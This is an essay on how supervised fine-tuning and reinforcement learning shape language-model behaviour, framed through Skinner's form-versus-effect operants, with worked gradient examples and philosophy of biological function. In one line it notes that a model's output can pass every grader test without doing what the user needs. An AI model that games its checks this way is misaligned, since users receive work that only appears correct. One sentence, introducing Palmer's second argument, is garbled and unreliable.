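# Form and effect in imitation learning and reinforcement learning

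## Classes of behavior and the two ways of training a model

Psychologists can classify an animal's behavior by the form of the movement or by its effect. For example, in a box where each press of a lever releases a food pellet, a hungry rat may press with its paw or its nose. The two movements look different, but B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who began the experimental study of this kind of behavior around 1930, would have counted them as one unit because both move the lever and so release food. He called such a unit an operant.

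Developers of AI language models (programs that generate text a piece at a time) face a similar choice of what to hold fixed. After general training on very large amounts of text, they refine a model by two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply examples of good responses and adjust the model until it is more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure rates each one, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. SFT thus gives the model a form to reproduce, while RL gives it a result to reach. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems that SFT yields behavior held together by its form and RL yields behavior held together by its result, partly because psychologists still disagree about how far a shared result can hold a class of behavior together, even in rats.

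### Topography, effect and the operant

Skinner called the form of a response its topography, meaning the movement made, its direction and force, and the muscles involved. The effect of a response is what it brings about. Skinner (1938) came to this distinction in *The Behavior of Organisms* through a problem with the older science of reflexes. A reflex is a response to something that has just happened to the animal, as when a cinder in the eye makes the lid close. Much behavior has no such trigger that an observer can find, and Skinner called it "operant" to point to an event that comes afterwards. An operant's rate rises when food or some other reinforcer follows it and falls again when the reinforcer stops coming, a process known as extinction.

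No two presses of a lever are exactly alike, and Skinner wrote that the number of distinguishable acts that will move it is "indefinite and very large", so measuring a rate of response requires deciding which acts to count. He decided by checking whether the resulting curves were smooth. When every act that moves the lever is counted, the rate plotted over time gives smooth curves for learning and extinction. Counting only the presses made in one particular way makes the curves less smooth, because the omitted presses were contributing to the same process. Within limits, then, one press can be substituted for another. On this view, a class of responses is real when its members change in strength together, and the experimenter has to discover its boundaries.

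It is easy to make up a class that fails the test. Skinner's example was all reflexes in which the animal's center of gravity moves north, which groups unrelated activities. He had already stated the general rule in his 1935 paper, "The Generic Nature of the Concepts of Stimulus and Response". As quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 34*, no property defines a class "until its experimental reality has been demonstrated".

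For learned operants, the experimenter's condition for giving food sets the boundary of the class. If food comes whenever the lever goes down, the class includes every response that pushes it down. If the animal must use a certain group of muscles to get food, the class shrinks to responses that use those muscles. Reinforcement can therefore pick out a form as well as an effect, which will matter a good deal when the learner is a language model and the reward is a score.

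Sorting behavior by form and sorting it by effect can give different classes. Skinner (1969), in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, discussed a person who flips a light switch and thereby both lights the room and alerts a prowler. The movement is the same, but its two consequences define two operants, and either consequence may be what keeps the person flipping switches. Different movements can also have the same effect. Skinner cited an experiment by Peterson on young ducklings, for which getting closer to the mother is reinforcing, even when a mechanical contrivance brings the duckling closer only if it walks away from her. But Skinner would not accept "proximity seeking" as an operant on the basis of a common effect alone. All its instances would also have to vary together under common influences, which he thought unlikely.

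A form class is a set of responses that an animal or a model learns and carries over together because they look alike. An effect class is a set of responses that an animal or a model learns and carries over together because they have the same effect. Skinner's operant is the standard example.

### Can a shared effect hold a class together by itself?

Textbooks often define a response class as a group of responses that vary in form but have the same effect on the environment. In *On Response Strength and the Concept of Response Classes*, Palmer (2021) objects that this definition can lead readers to think form is irrelevant. It would put adding up a column of figures by hand, using a calculator and asking a friend in one class. Palmer proposes extinction as a test. When the calculator's batteries are dead, a person soon stops pressing its keys and starts adding by hand, so extinguishing the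 first response has not extinguished the second and, if anything, has made it more likely.

He has a second argument, which I find the harder one to get around is not needed to see its force: 

Palmer's second argument concerns a rat that occasionally moves the lever by lashing its tail while it nibbles a screw on the side wall. If each pellet strengthened every response that moves the lever, whatever its form, then each ordinary press would also strengthen tail-lashing, and the two would soon be equally frequent. Palmer thinks this is untenable.

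He therefore wants to keep "response class" for responses that rise and fall together under reinforcement and extinction because they overlap in form. He calls responses with common consequences a "functional class". Its members vary together with motivation (somebody who no longer needs the total will neither add nor ask a friend), but they need not rise and fall together when one of them is reinforced or extinguished. The proposal rests on the idea that reinforcement strengthens small elements of a response, and so also strengthens any other response that contains those elements. On that account, the paw press and the nose press belong to the same response class only to the extent that they share elements.

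Other behavior analysts define operants differently. The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's glossary entry *generalized operant* describes operants as "purely functional units" and explains that people think of them in terms of form because functional and formal classes so often overlap. Skinner does not settle the matter. Palmer quotes him as holding that topography and consequences together define an operant, but that sentence is about the light switch, and the same note adds that reinforcing one response makes responses of quite different topography more probable.

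The class of responses an experimenter sets out to reinforce can also differ from the class the animal is recorded making, and *Response Classes* (2013) points out that the term is used for both. In Palmer's example, an animal that must press a lever with a minimum force will typically also make many presses too weak to count. Reinforcement can produce these failures because they resemble the presses that succeed. If form affects what animals learn from consequences, it may also affect what a language model learns from a score.

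### How the two methods train a model

A trained model implements a policy, which maps each situation to probabilities of responses. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, starting with the user's prompt. Imitation learning and reinforcement learning both change the policy. The base model is the model before the training under study.

In SFT, a person or another model writes the responses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual data as prompts paired with expert-written answers, though a larger model often writes the demonstrations instead. Training goes through each demonstration one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model to make that token more likely. Because the probabilities must add up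 to one, the alternatives become less likely, including any that would have led to an equally good answer.

In RL, the training data are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained produces the responses. A reward function, which developers write by hand or fit to data such as human preferences, scores each response, so RL doesn't require example answers. The procedure then compares each score with a baseline. In one common scheme, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the baseline is the average score of those responses. Training makes responses that score above the average more probable and those that score below it less probable.

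An SFT model learns from text that a demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues from its own text. If it makes a slip that no demonstrator made, it is in a situation that its training examples didn't cover, and, as Jiang and colleagues note, errors can compound. Researchers call test conditions that differ systematically from the training conditions out-of-distribution (OOD).

The effects of the two methods are seldom easy to separate, because developers usually apply SFT before RL, so the model has often already learned from demonstrations when RL begins. The methods are also more similar mathematically than their descriptions suggest. One can write SFT as a special case of RL in which only an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward. In Skinner's terms, this corresponds to the experimenter who rewards the use of particular muscles.

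### Form and effect in text

The form of a language model's response is its string of tokens, and the effect is what that string brings about. In training, only the part of the effect that the reward function records counts. This may be a grader's verdict on the final answer to a mathematics problem, or a change in an environment, such as a new file or a phone setting that has been turned off. The recorded part can be much narrower than the whole effect, since a program may pass every test the grader runs and still not do what its user needs.

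Form can vary most in the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Judging this text step by step is difficult and costly, so developers often reward the correctness of the final answer instead. Two correct solutions to a quadratic equation, one by factoring and one by the quadratic formula, then earn the same score even though they share hardly a line. As with the light switch, the same form can also have different effects. A command that deletes everything in the current folder is the same string wherever the model issues it, but it can be harmless or ruinous depending on the folder.

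The distinction nearly disappears when answers are one word long. If a model is asked for the capital of France, a strict grader accepts only "Paris" and perhaps a variant or two in punctuation. SFT on that word and RL that rewards it both raise the probability of practically the same string, so a correct answer afterwards does not show what the model has learned. Skinner argued that a single reinforced response in an animal does not show which of its properties earned the reinforcement, and that finding out requires surveying many instances. Researchers can still distinguish the methods using short answers, but only by changing the situation so that the old word is no longer correct.

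### The hypothesis

Suppose training raises the probability of a correct factoring solution to the earlier quadratic equation. Training may also change the probability of two other responses. One uses the general formula and reaches the same roots, so it shares the effect but little of the form. The other copies the factoring almost word for word but makes a sign error and gets the wrong roots. The hypothesis is that SFT on the factoring solution will raise the probability of the faulty copy more than that of the formula solution, and that RL with a reward for correct roots will do the reverse.

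A second part concerns what carries over to new situations. If a change in the task means that the familiar form no longer produces the result, a model with a form class should go on producing the form, while a model with an effect class should shift to some other response that does produce the result. (Whether it shifts at once or only after further reward depends on what controls the response at that moment, which is a separate matter from how it was learned.)

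Both parts of the hypothesis are about how training changes the base model. If a model could already solve quadratics by either method before training, and still can afterward, we learn nothing about how the training grouped the two methods. Both parts are also matters of degree. It would count against the hypothesis if demonstrations of factoring improved a model's use of the formula as much as its factoring, or if the gains from RL were limited to the wordings that happened to earn reward.

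The prediction does not depend on the method's name either. Jiang and colleagues describe an RL method that scores each step of the model's reasoning by how closely it matches an expert's. Because this reward depends on form, the hypothesis predicts a form class.

Palmer's tail-lashing rat poses the most difficult problem for the RL half. RL rewards only the responses that the model produces. If the model produces both kinds of solution during training, each can be strengthened by its own rewards, and the record will contain different forms with one effect even though rewarding one never strengthened the other. To find out whether they belong to one effect class, an experimenter would have to reward one and check whether the other becomes more frequent, or stop rewarding one and check whether both become less frequent. The result may differ from the rat's, because two solutions that share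 few words may still use the same computations inside the network. Rewarding one could then strengthen the other through elements that do not appear in the text.

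## What the two training objectives treat as equivalent

Training on one response changes the model's probabilities for others, including responses that nobody demonstrated and the model never tried. Each method's formula determines which probabilities rise and which fall. In their textbook versions, SFT separates the demonstrated string from everything else, and RL separates high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. But this contrast depends less on the method than on the developer's rule for selecting responses, and a different rule can make either method behave like the other.

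### The two objectives

Let x be the prompt, y a response, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y after x. In SFT, each prompt comes with a demonstrated response d, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its probabilities) to reduce a loss:

SFT loss = −log π(d | x), averaged over the demonstrations

This is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstration. It is zero if the model is certain to produce d, and it grows without limit as the probability of d approaches zero. The loss is a sum of one term per token of d, and the term is larger when the model assigned that token a lower probability. The formula has no term for any other response, or for whether d worked.

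In RL, y is the model's own response and r(x, y) is its score. Training tries to raise the expected score, usually by following the policy gradient:

policy gradient = average, over the model's own responses y, of (r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The number b is a baseline, usually included to reduce noise in the gradient estimate, and r(x, y) − b is called the advantage of y. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) repeats the standard result that the baseline does not affect the expected gradient as long as the samples come from the current model.

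Two responses to the same prompt with equal scores therefore get the same multiplier, however different they are, and in this formal sense RL treats them as equivalent. Their wording still affects the direction of the update, because training can only raise the probability of a particular string.

### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a model can answer the earlier quadratic equation in three ways. Response A uses the general formula, B factors correctly, and C factors with a sign error. A and B get the right roots and earn a reward of 1, while C earns 0. The base model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.4 to C. The demonstrator always gives response B.

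The model gives each response a score called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. An SFT step on B raises B's logit by 1 minus B's probability and lowers every other logit by that response's probability, all multiplied by the step size. Before that multiplication, the changes are −0.5 for A, +0.9 for B and −0.4 for C. SFT lowers A's logit more than C's, even though A solves the equation and C doesn't, only because A was more probable to begin with. The difference is larger in probabilities, where a small step lowers A's almost three times as much as C's.

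Under RL, with the average reward of 0.6 as the baseline, A and B each have an advantage of 0.4 and C has an advantage of −0.6. Averaged over many samples, a response's logit changes by its probability times its advantage, which gives +0.20 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.24 for C. The logits of both successful responses rise, but A's rises five times as fast because the model produces A five times as often. Le Roux and colleagues point out that an ordinary policy gradient can take a long time to raise the probability of a successful response that the model rarely produces. SFT raises B's logit more than twenty times as fast as RL does.

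Single updates can differ from the averages. When the model produces A, the update is +0.20 for A, −0.04 for B and −0.16 for C, so rewarding one success slightly lowers the other. B becomes more likely when the model produces B and is rewarded, or when it produces C and fails, which frees probability for both A and B. As with Palmer's tail-lashing rat, having the same result as A does not let B benefit from A's reward, unless the two share computations inside the network.

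### Responses that share an opening

The example so far treats each response as a single choice, but language models generate responses one token at a time, and their responses overlap. Suppose B and C begin with the same words, because both start by factoring, and A begins differently. The shared opening has a probability of 0.5, and after it the model continues with B one time in five.

With separate logits at each choice, a small SFT step on B changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C in the proportions −0.50, +1.78 and +0.18. C becomes more likely, although it fails and nobody demonstrated it, because the gain from the opening it shares with B outweighs the loss where the two diverge. So SFT lowers the probability of every undemonstrated response only when the responses are separate options. At the level of tokens, it can make a near copy of the demonstration more likely. The hypothesis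 predicted this for the faulty factoring solution, and here it follows from arithmetic, without assuming anything about how networks generalize.

RL is also sensitive to form. The same calculation for the expected policy gradient gives +0.20 for A, −0.07 for B and −0.23 for C. B's probability falls at first, even though B always earns the full reward, because its opening usually leads to C. With a penalty for moving away from the base model, B's probability at the optimum is higher than at the start, but a run that stops early can leave it lower. Palmer's account, in which reinforcement acts on small elements shared by several responses, describes this calculation better than a purely functional definition of the operant.

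### Where each objective leads

The SFT loss in the example is lowest when the model always produces B. The expected reward is highest when the model never produces C, regardless of how it splits its outputs between A and B. The split that a training run approaches depends on the run's path. Because the more likely successful output gains probability faster, A's lead over B grows.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Jiang and colleagues give the general form, in which training maximizes

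expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the price of departing from the base model. The policy that maximizes this objective is

best π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one. Because A and B earn the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 5 to 1 whatever the value of β. With β = 1 the result is 0.67 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.20 for C. As β shrinks toward zero, the probabilities approach 0.83, 0.17 and 0. (Whether trained models keep such ratios in practice is a matter for experiment.)

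Equal reward therefore doesn't imply equal probability. Under the KL penalty, A and B keep the base model's 5 to 1 ratio. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a version of the objective that replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which favors spreading probability widely. Under that objective, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to exp(r), so A and B would both end at 0.42.

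### SFT written as reward training

SFT is equivalent to RL with a reward for exact copies only if each sample is also weighted. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite the SFT gradient as a policy gradient over the model's own samples, in which a copy of the demonstration gets a reward of 1 and each sample is weighted by 1 divided by its probability. In the example, the weight on B is 10. An RL run with a reward of 10 for B and 0 for A and C would have an average reward of 1, and its expected logit changes would be −0.5 for A, +0.9 for B and −0.4 for C, the same as in SFT.

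The difference between the two methods can therefore come entirely from the reward. Rewarding correct roots gives A and B the same score and C a lower one, while rewarding only an exact match treats A and C as equally wrong.

Wu and colleagues worry more about the weight. It becomes very large when the model gives a demonstration a very low probability, and they argue that training then overfits to rare strings. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, which cancels the weight. In the three-way example, this shrinks the SFT step to a tenth of its size without changing its direction, so B is still the only right answer. In a large data set, DFT changes the relative emphasis on different tokens and examples.

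That change had a large effect in their experiments. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, average accuracy was 15.9 percent before training, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after DFT. Both methods copied the same demonstrations, so much of SFT's weakness in this test came from its weighting. The difference between form and effect is therefore only one possible explanation when RL beats SFT elsewhere.

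The weighting is still partly connected to form. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses in training sets with responses that models wrote for the same problems. A small number of outlying tokens distinguished the two, and Zhang and colleagues connect these tokens with style, for example with conjunctions and transitional words. SFT pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while DFT gives them little weight. DFT may therefore work partly by imitating the demonstrator's style less closely, although Wu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

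Zhang and colleagues also changed the demonstrations. In their procedure, Hinted Decoding, the model rewrites each solution while it can see the correct answer. Where the next token is an open choice, which is usually a matter of style, the procedure relies more on the probabilities the model would assign without the answer. At critical points, it relies on the probabilities the model assigns with the answer. The rewritten solution keeps the result but drops much of the form that was foreign to the model, so SFT on it teaches less style.

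DFT can also make a model worse. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a general-purpose language model, on 10,000 medical questions. Its average score on three medical tests was 31.4 percent before training, 33.4 percent after SFT and 29.2 percent after DFT. They attribute the drop to a feedback loop in which training concentrates on demonstrations that are already probable under the model and moves it away from the base model. Adding a KL penalty to DFT raised the score to 42.0 percent, which supports their diagnosis.

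### Selecting demonstrations by their result

A developer can also filter the data for success before SFT begins. In the example, the developer would sample the base model many times, discard every C and fine-tune on the rest. Of the remaining responses, five-sixths (0.83) are A and one-sixth (0.17) are B. The SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces these shares, which are also the probabilities that RL approaches as its KL penalty shrinks.

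The first step of SFT on the model's own successes is also proportional to the expected policy gradient. It changes the logits by +0.33, +0.07 and −0.40, which is the gradient divided by the base model's success rate of 0.6. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Training | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Probabilities at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations of B | −0.50 | +0.90 | −0.40 | B 1.00 |
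| RL with a reward for success | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 | A 0.83, B 0.17 (as the KL penalty shrinks to zero) |
| SFT on the model's own successes | +0.33 | +0.07 | −0.40 | A 0.83, B 0.17 |
| SFT on demonstrations, half A and half B | 0.00 | +0.40 | −0.40 | A 0.50, B 0.50 |
| RL with a reward for matching B | −0.05 | +0.09 | −0.04 | B 1.00 |

So an SFT run can select by effect, and an RL run can select by form. For SFT on filtered successes, the hypothesis should predict an effect class.

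*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes a more general connection, in which SFT on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are sparse, meaning that most responses earn nothing. Zhu and colleagues derive such a bound from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the current model's probability for a response divided by the base model's. The current model's expected reward equals the average of u times the reward over the base model's responses. Replacing u with 1 + log u in that average gives a lower bound that rises with the log-probability of the successful responses, which SFT increases.

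The two sides are equal when u is 1, that is, when the model has not yet moved from the base model. As the model moves further away, the bound becomes looser, and an improvement in the SFT loss becomes a less reliable guide to the expected reward. Drawing a fresh batch of samples from the current model makes the two sides equal again. Qin and Springenberg instead tighten the bound by reweighting the existing examples.

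Le Roux and colleagues name STaR, ReST and ReST-EM among several established methods that alternate between sampling, filtering and SFT. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version on grade-school word problems. In each of four rounds, the model Gemma-2-2B wrote solutions, a filter removed those with wrong answers, and SFT used 2,000 of the rest. First-attempt accuracy rose from 41.9 to 57.6 percent.

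They argue that this procedure approximates a policy gradient, but they assume that the gradients of a right and a wrong solution are equal and opposite at the steps where the two solutions differ. This assumption fails for A and C in the example. It is also unnecessary at the start of training if failures get a reward of 0, because the filtered SFT step and the expected policy gradient then point in the same direction.

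In the same work, the model's first-attempt accuracy was 52.5 percent after one round of training on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, against 45.5 percent after SFT on 2,000 human solutions. Human-written reference solutions should also reach the right answer, so both sets select for the same result. They differ in form, and the model's own solutions were already probable before training. The two versions tied at 83.0 percent when only one of 20 attempts had to be right. The test also required answers to match the reference exactly, including formatting, so some of the gain in first-attempt accuracy may be a gain in form.

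Le Roux and colleagues object that filtering discards the information in failures and keeps the model close to the policy that produced the samples, which limits progress until someone draws a new batch. *Agent Q* (2024), which trained agents to act on the web, reports that fine-tuning on filtered successes tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly in reasoning. In the example, the first steps of the two methods agree, so such a shortfall would have to come from what happens later or from noise in finite samples.

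Current training pipelines often use both methods and select for success in each. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, begins with SFT on verified action sequences and continues with RL in which the task's outcome determines the reward. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes two common ways of building SFT data automatically: copying correct solution attempts from a stronger model and repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output. An experiment that compares "SFT" with "RL" in such a pipeline may therefore compare two ways of learning from successes.

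Filtering for correctness can only remove responses, so any variety still has to come from the model that generates them. If a stronger model always solves by factoring, filtering its solutions leaves only factoring. The student is then trained only on B, and SFT lowers the probability of A, just as it did with the unfiltered demonstrator.

### Several demonstrated forms

Varied demonstrations can supply it too. If the demonstrator uses A half the time and B half the time, the SFT step leaves A's logit unchanged, raises B's and lowers C's, and the optimum is an even split between A and B. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains more generally that SFT minimizes the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the model's. This divergence becomes very large when the demonstrator gives a response some probability and the model gives it almost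 none, so the model has to cover everything the demonstrator does. Sun calls this tendency mass-covering. The reverse divergence penalizes the model for producing what the demonstrator wouldn't, and the model can do well by concentrating on one common response.

A model that can produce two successful forms hasn't necessarily learned the effect they share. Suppose a fourth response, completing the square, also gives the right roots but never appears in the demonstrations. SFT lowers its probability along with C's, whereas RL raises it if the model sometimes samples it and its advantage is positive. Or suppose the demonstrator makes the sign error one time in ten. SFT then trains the model to give C with probability 0.1, because the error is part of the distribution being matched, but a reward for correct roots would remove it.

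The practical difference between the two objectives shrinks as demonstrations become more varied and more accurate. With enough demonstrations, the forms they show may include nearly every successful response that a test could contain. An experimenter then can't tell from the trained model's responses alone whether it learned to reproduce those forms or to achieve the result.

### Rewards for form

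In the table's last row, the RL reward is 1 for B and 0 for anything else. This is Wu and colleagues' exact-match reward without the extra weight, and it trains the model toward B as surely as SFT does, but more slowly. Rewards used in practice are usually less strict. The step-matching method from the previous section is one example, and Jiang and colleagues describe another, One-Token Rollout, which treats the choice of each token as a complete RL episode and uses the demonstrator's token as the reward. It uses the policy gradient, but the demonstrator's text still determines what counts as success.

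Many rewards depend on both form and effect. For example, a developer may give a reward of 1 for correct roots and a further 0.5 for a preferred format that only B uses. With β = 1, A is still 3 times as likely as B under the KL-penalized optimum. With β = 0.1, B is about 30 times as likely as A. The formula for the best policy divides every difference in reward by β, so when the penalty is weak, a modest bonus for format can determine which of two successful responses is more likely.

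### Inferring the result from demonstrations

A demonstration can also be evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. In inverse reinforcement learning, a developer fits a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on it with ordinary RL. If the inferred function rewards correct roots, A earns as much as B even though nobody demonstrated A. In that case, the demonstrations determine what is rewarded, and the policy learns to reproduce their result.

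The argument for this detour is that a goal can be simpler than the behavior that reaches it. Swamy and colleagues use a maze as an example. A learner can learn a reward function from only some paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, marked as better than anything else, but to learn the best policy directly it needs examples that determine which way to turn in every cell.

But demonstrations may not determine the reward. If a demonstrator always solves the same equation by factoring, the demonstrations fit a reward for correct roots and a reward for factoring equally well. To tell the two apart, the learner needs to see the demonstrator do something else when factoring fails or is impractical. Skinner's light switch example is ambiguous in the same way.

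Adversarial imitation, another family of methods, trains a second network to tell the demonstrator's behavior from the model's and rewards the model for being hard to distinguish. Sun describes versions that compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and what it does there. For a robot, one could leave out the movements and compare only the states, such as where the objects end up. Different movements that put a cup on the same shelf would then count as equivalent.

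This works less well for text. In Sun's formulation, the state of a language model is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it, so matching the states means matching the strings. Different commands could lead to the same state only if the state included something outside the text, such as the files on a computer. Form may also be the easiest thing for the second network to detect. If a few transitional words are enough to tell two writers apart, as Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests, a model rewarded for being indistinguishable will probably learn those words before it learns correct algebra.

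### What reinforcement learning may still add

If SFT and RL can share a criterion, it isn't obvious why developers use RL. Swamy and colleagues study this question for preference data, in which people mark one of two responses as better. An offline method fits the policy directly to these judgments, while an online method fits a reward model to them and then trains the policy on the reward model's scores for new responses the policy generates. They prove that both methods have the same best solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions, optimization is exact, and both objectives treat the starting model the same way. Generating new responses also can't create new information about what people prefer.

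In a related result for demonstrations, a variant of SPIN that treats each demonstration as a preferred response and the model's own sample as a dispreferred one provably has the same expected update as SFT. This is because, as in the example, if A, B and C all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the expected policy gradient vanishes. On-policy sampling therefore separates responses by effect only if the reward distinguishes among them.

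Neither result makes SFT on B equivalent to RL with a reward for success. The grader in the example has information that A works, which demonstrations of B alone don't contain. The preference theorem compares methods that start from the same judgments.

Even with the same judgments, online training did better in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models to write summaries, using the same optimizer, starting model and preference data for online and offline training. Across training sets of different sizes, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by another language model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training added almost nothing, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make the optimization easier. Online training also improved an already trained policy when all the preference data came from a narrow source, so more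 varied data was not the whole explanation either.

Their preferred explanation is a gap between generation and verification. Judging a summary may take a simpler function than writing one, and a network can learn a simpler function from fewer examples. If so, RL searches only among policies that do well by some simple standard, while offline training searches among all policies. They found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as reward models as large as the policy.

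They then tried two ways to close the gap in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. In the first test, the summaries were only two words long, so writing one was hardly harder than judging it, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human reference. Judging by this standard requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows the text can write it out. Online training brought no improvement there.

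The ROUGE-L result fits the distinction between form and effect, since RL lost its advantage when it was rewarded for matching a string. But the distinction can't fully explain the results, because the advantage also nearly disappeared with two-word summaries, where the judge still rated quality. In Swamy and colleagues' explanation, RL's advantage depends on whether the criterion is simpler than the behavior that meets it. Rewards for results often meet this condition in long tasks. For example, a grader can check the roots of an equation without knowing how to find them.

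## Predictions for situations not met in training

Responses can form a class because of their effect in two ways. One is selection history, where the same kind of consequence may have made all of them more likely in the past. The other is present control, where the learner produces them only as long as they will still bring about that consequence. Rewarding a model for correct roots gives its factoring a selection history, but that doesn't mean the model would stop factoring if the user no longer wanted the roots. Selection history and present control usually go together in training, so telling them apart takes situations that training did not include.

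### Selection history and present control

In his 1973 article "Functions", the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing has a function if it is there because of something it does, and that effect results from its being there. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and describes much of the later work as refining its idea.

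Artiga's (2010) conditions in *Learning and Selection Processes* make the word "because" more exact. Earlier things of the same kind must have had the effect, a selection process must have favored them over competitors that did something else, and this selection must partly explain why the present thing exists. Artiga argues that operant conditioning can meet these conditions, with the animal's acts as the competitors. RL seems to meet them in the same way, with the model's sampled responses as the competitors.

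Skinner (1981), in *Selection by Consequences*, treated reinforcement, natural selection and the evolution of cultures as three cases of one kind of causation. A species has eyes because some of its ancestors saw better and left more offspring, a process that involves no foresight. Likewise, he wrote, the consequences of operant behavior are "not what the behavior is now for"; they only resemble the consequences that shaped it. He also rejected the idea that people store a record of past rewards and consult it before acting. In his view, the rewards changed the people, who now act differently as a result. This is also a fair description of a model after reward training, since the scores have altered its parameters and the model need not still represent those scores.

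Selection can therefore produce behavior that looks purposeful but isn't sensitive to its result. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) gives an example from the biologists Collett and Land. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on the position and speed of her image on his retina. The turn puts him on course to meet her because females are about the same size and cruise at about the same speed. This behavior was selected because it led males to catch females, but a male makes the same turn for a pebble, a dried pea or a distant bird.

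Behavior may also depend on its result without a history of reward. Artiga reports an example from the philosopher Carolyn Price, in which a lion cub learns what to hunt, and how, by watching older lions before it can hunt. If the cub changes course when the prey does on its first hunt, its behavior already depends on the result, though no reward has yet reinforced its own hunting.

Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals while supervised learning does not. Butlin reasons that reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs. That makes present control more plausible after reward training, especially in tasks with many steps. But a system can exploit an effect that was regular in training and still, like the hoverfly, be unable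 to adjust when the effect fails.

### Responses that nobody has rewarded

A response that the learner has never produced has no selection history of its own. As quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5*, Skinner held that reinforcement changes "the future probability of responses in the same class", not the response it follows, which is already over. This leaves open which future responses belong to the class. *Response Classes* similarly asks where a class exists before the animal emits any of its members, and offers no ready answer.

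Past rewards alone can't settle the question, because any finite record of them fits many classes. Millikan illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. An operation called "quus" gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A person who has only added numbers below 57 has followed the rules for addition and quus equally well, yet the two rules give different answers for 68 and 57. Similarly, a run of rewarded factoring solutions fits "factor", "find the roots" and "factor on weekdays".

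Something else has to connect the new response with the old ones. It may be a shared internal cause, such as Palmer's small elements of a response, or a computation that reward has strengthened and the new response also uses. Whether two responses share a cause depends on the learner, and a list of its rewards doesn't show it.

An explicit rule can also extend a class. In his foreword to a reprint of Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Palmer points out that people often get a complex task right the first time. Someone driving to Boston, for example, consults a map rather than making a series of trips that each end a little closer. Skinner called this rule-governed behavior. An instruction to find the roots by any method could likewise lead a learner to use a method that had never been rewarded.

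But the learner itself must follow the rule. If only the observer holds it, the class is no better than Skinner's group of reflexes that move the animal north. Millikan adds that a rule in words needs interpreting, and that any further rule for interpreting it would need interpreting too. Following instructions must therefore eventually depend on a competence that no instruction spells out, so a suitable internal cause is needed after all.

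### The reply from the historical account

Defenders of the historical account answer the quus problem well by pointing out that a rule can fit past successes without explaining them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate Millikan's answer with a bent version of the hoverfly's rule, under which the fly should destroy itself if the image moves at a speed no image has ever had. Every past success fits the bent rule as well as the ordinary one. But no male ever caught a female because his behavior matched the bent rule, so following it is not among the fly's biological purposes. The same argument rules out "factor on weekdays".

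Artiga's chameleon example extends the answer to new forms. Natural selection favored a mechanism that matches the animal's skin color to the surface it is sitting on. On a surface of a new color, a chameleon may turn a color that no chameleon has turned before. The new color still belongs with the old ones because the same mechanism produced it by the same rule. A selection history can therefore cover responses that have never occurred, if it selected a mechanism that relates responses to situations in a general way.

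The historical account is less useful for prediction. Millikan's purposes are standards that behavior can fail to meet, so knowing what a response is supposed to achieve does not tell us what the learner will do. Several rules can also explain the same successes. Artiga attributes two functions to the chameleon's mechanism, matching the surface and hiding the animal from predators. If a new predator hunted by smell, matching would no longer hide the chameleon, and we could predict that it would go on matching only if we knew how the mechanism worked.

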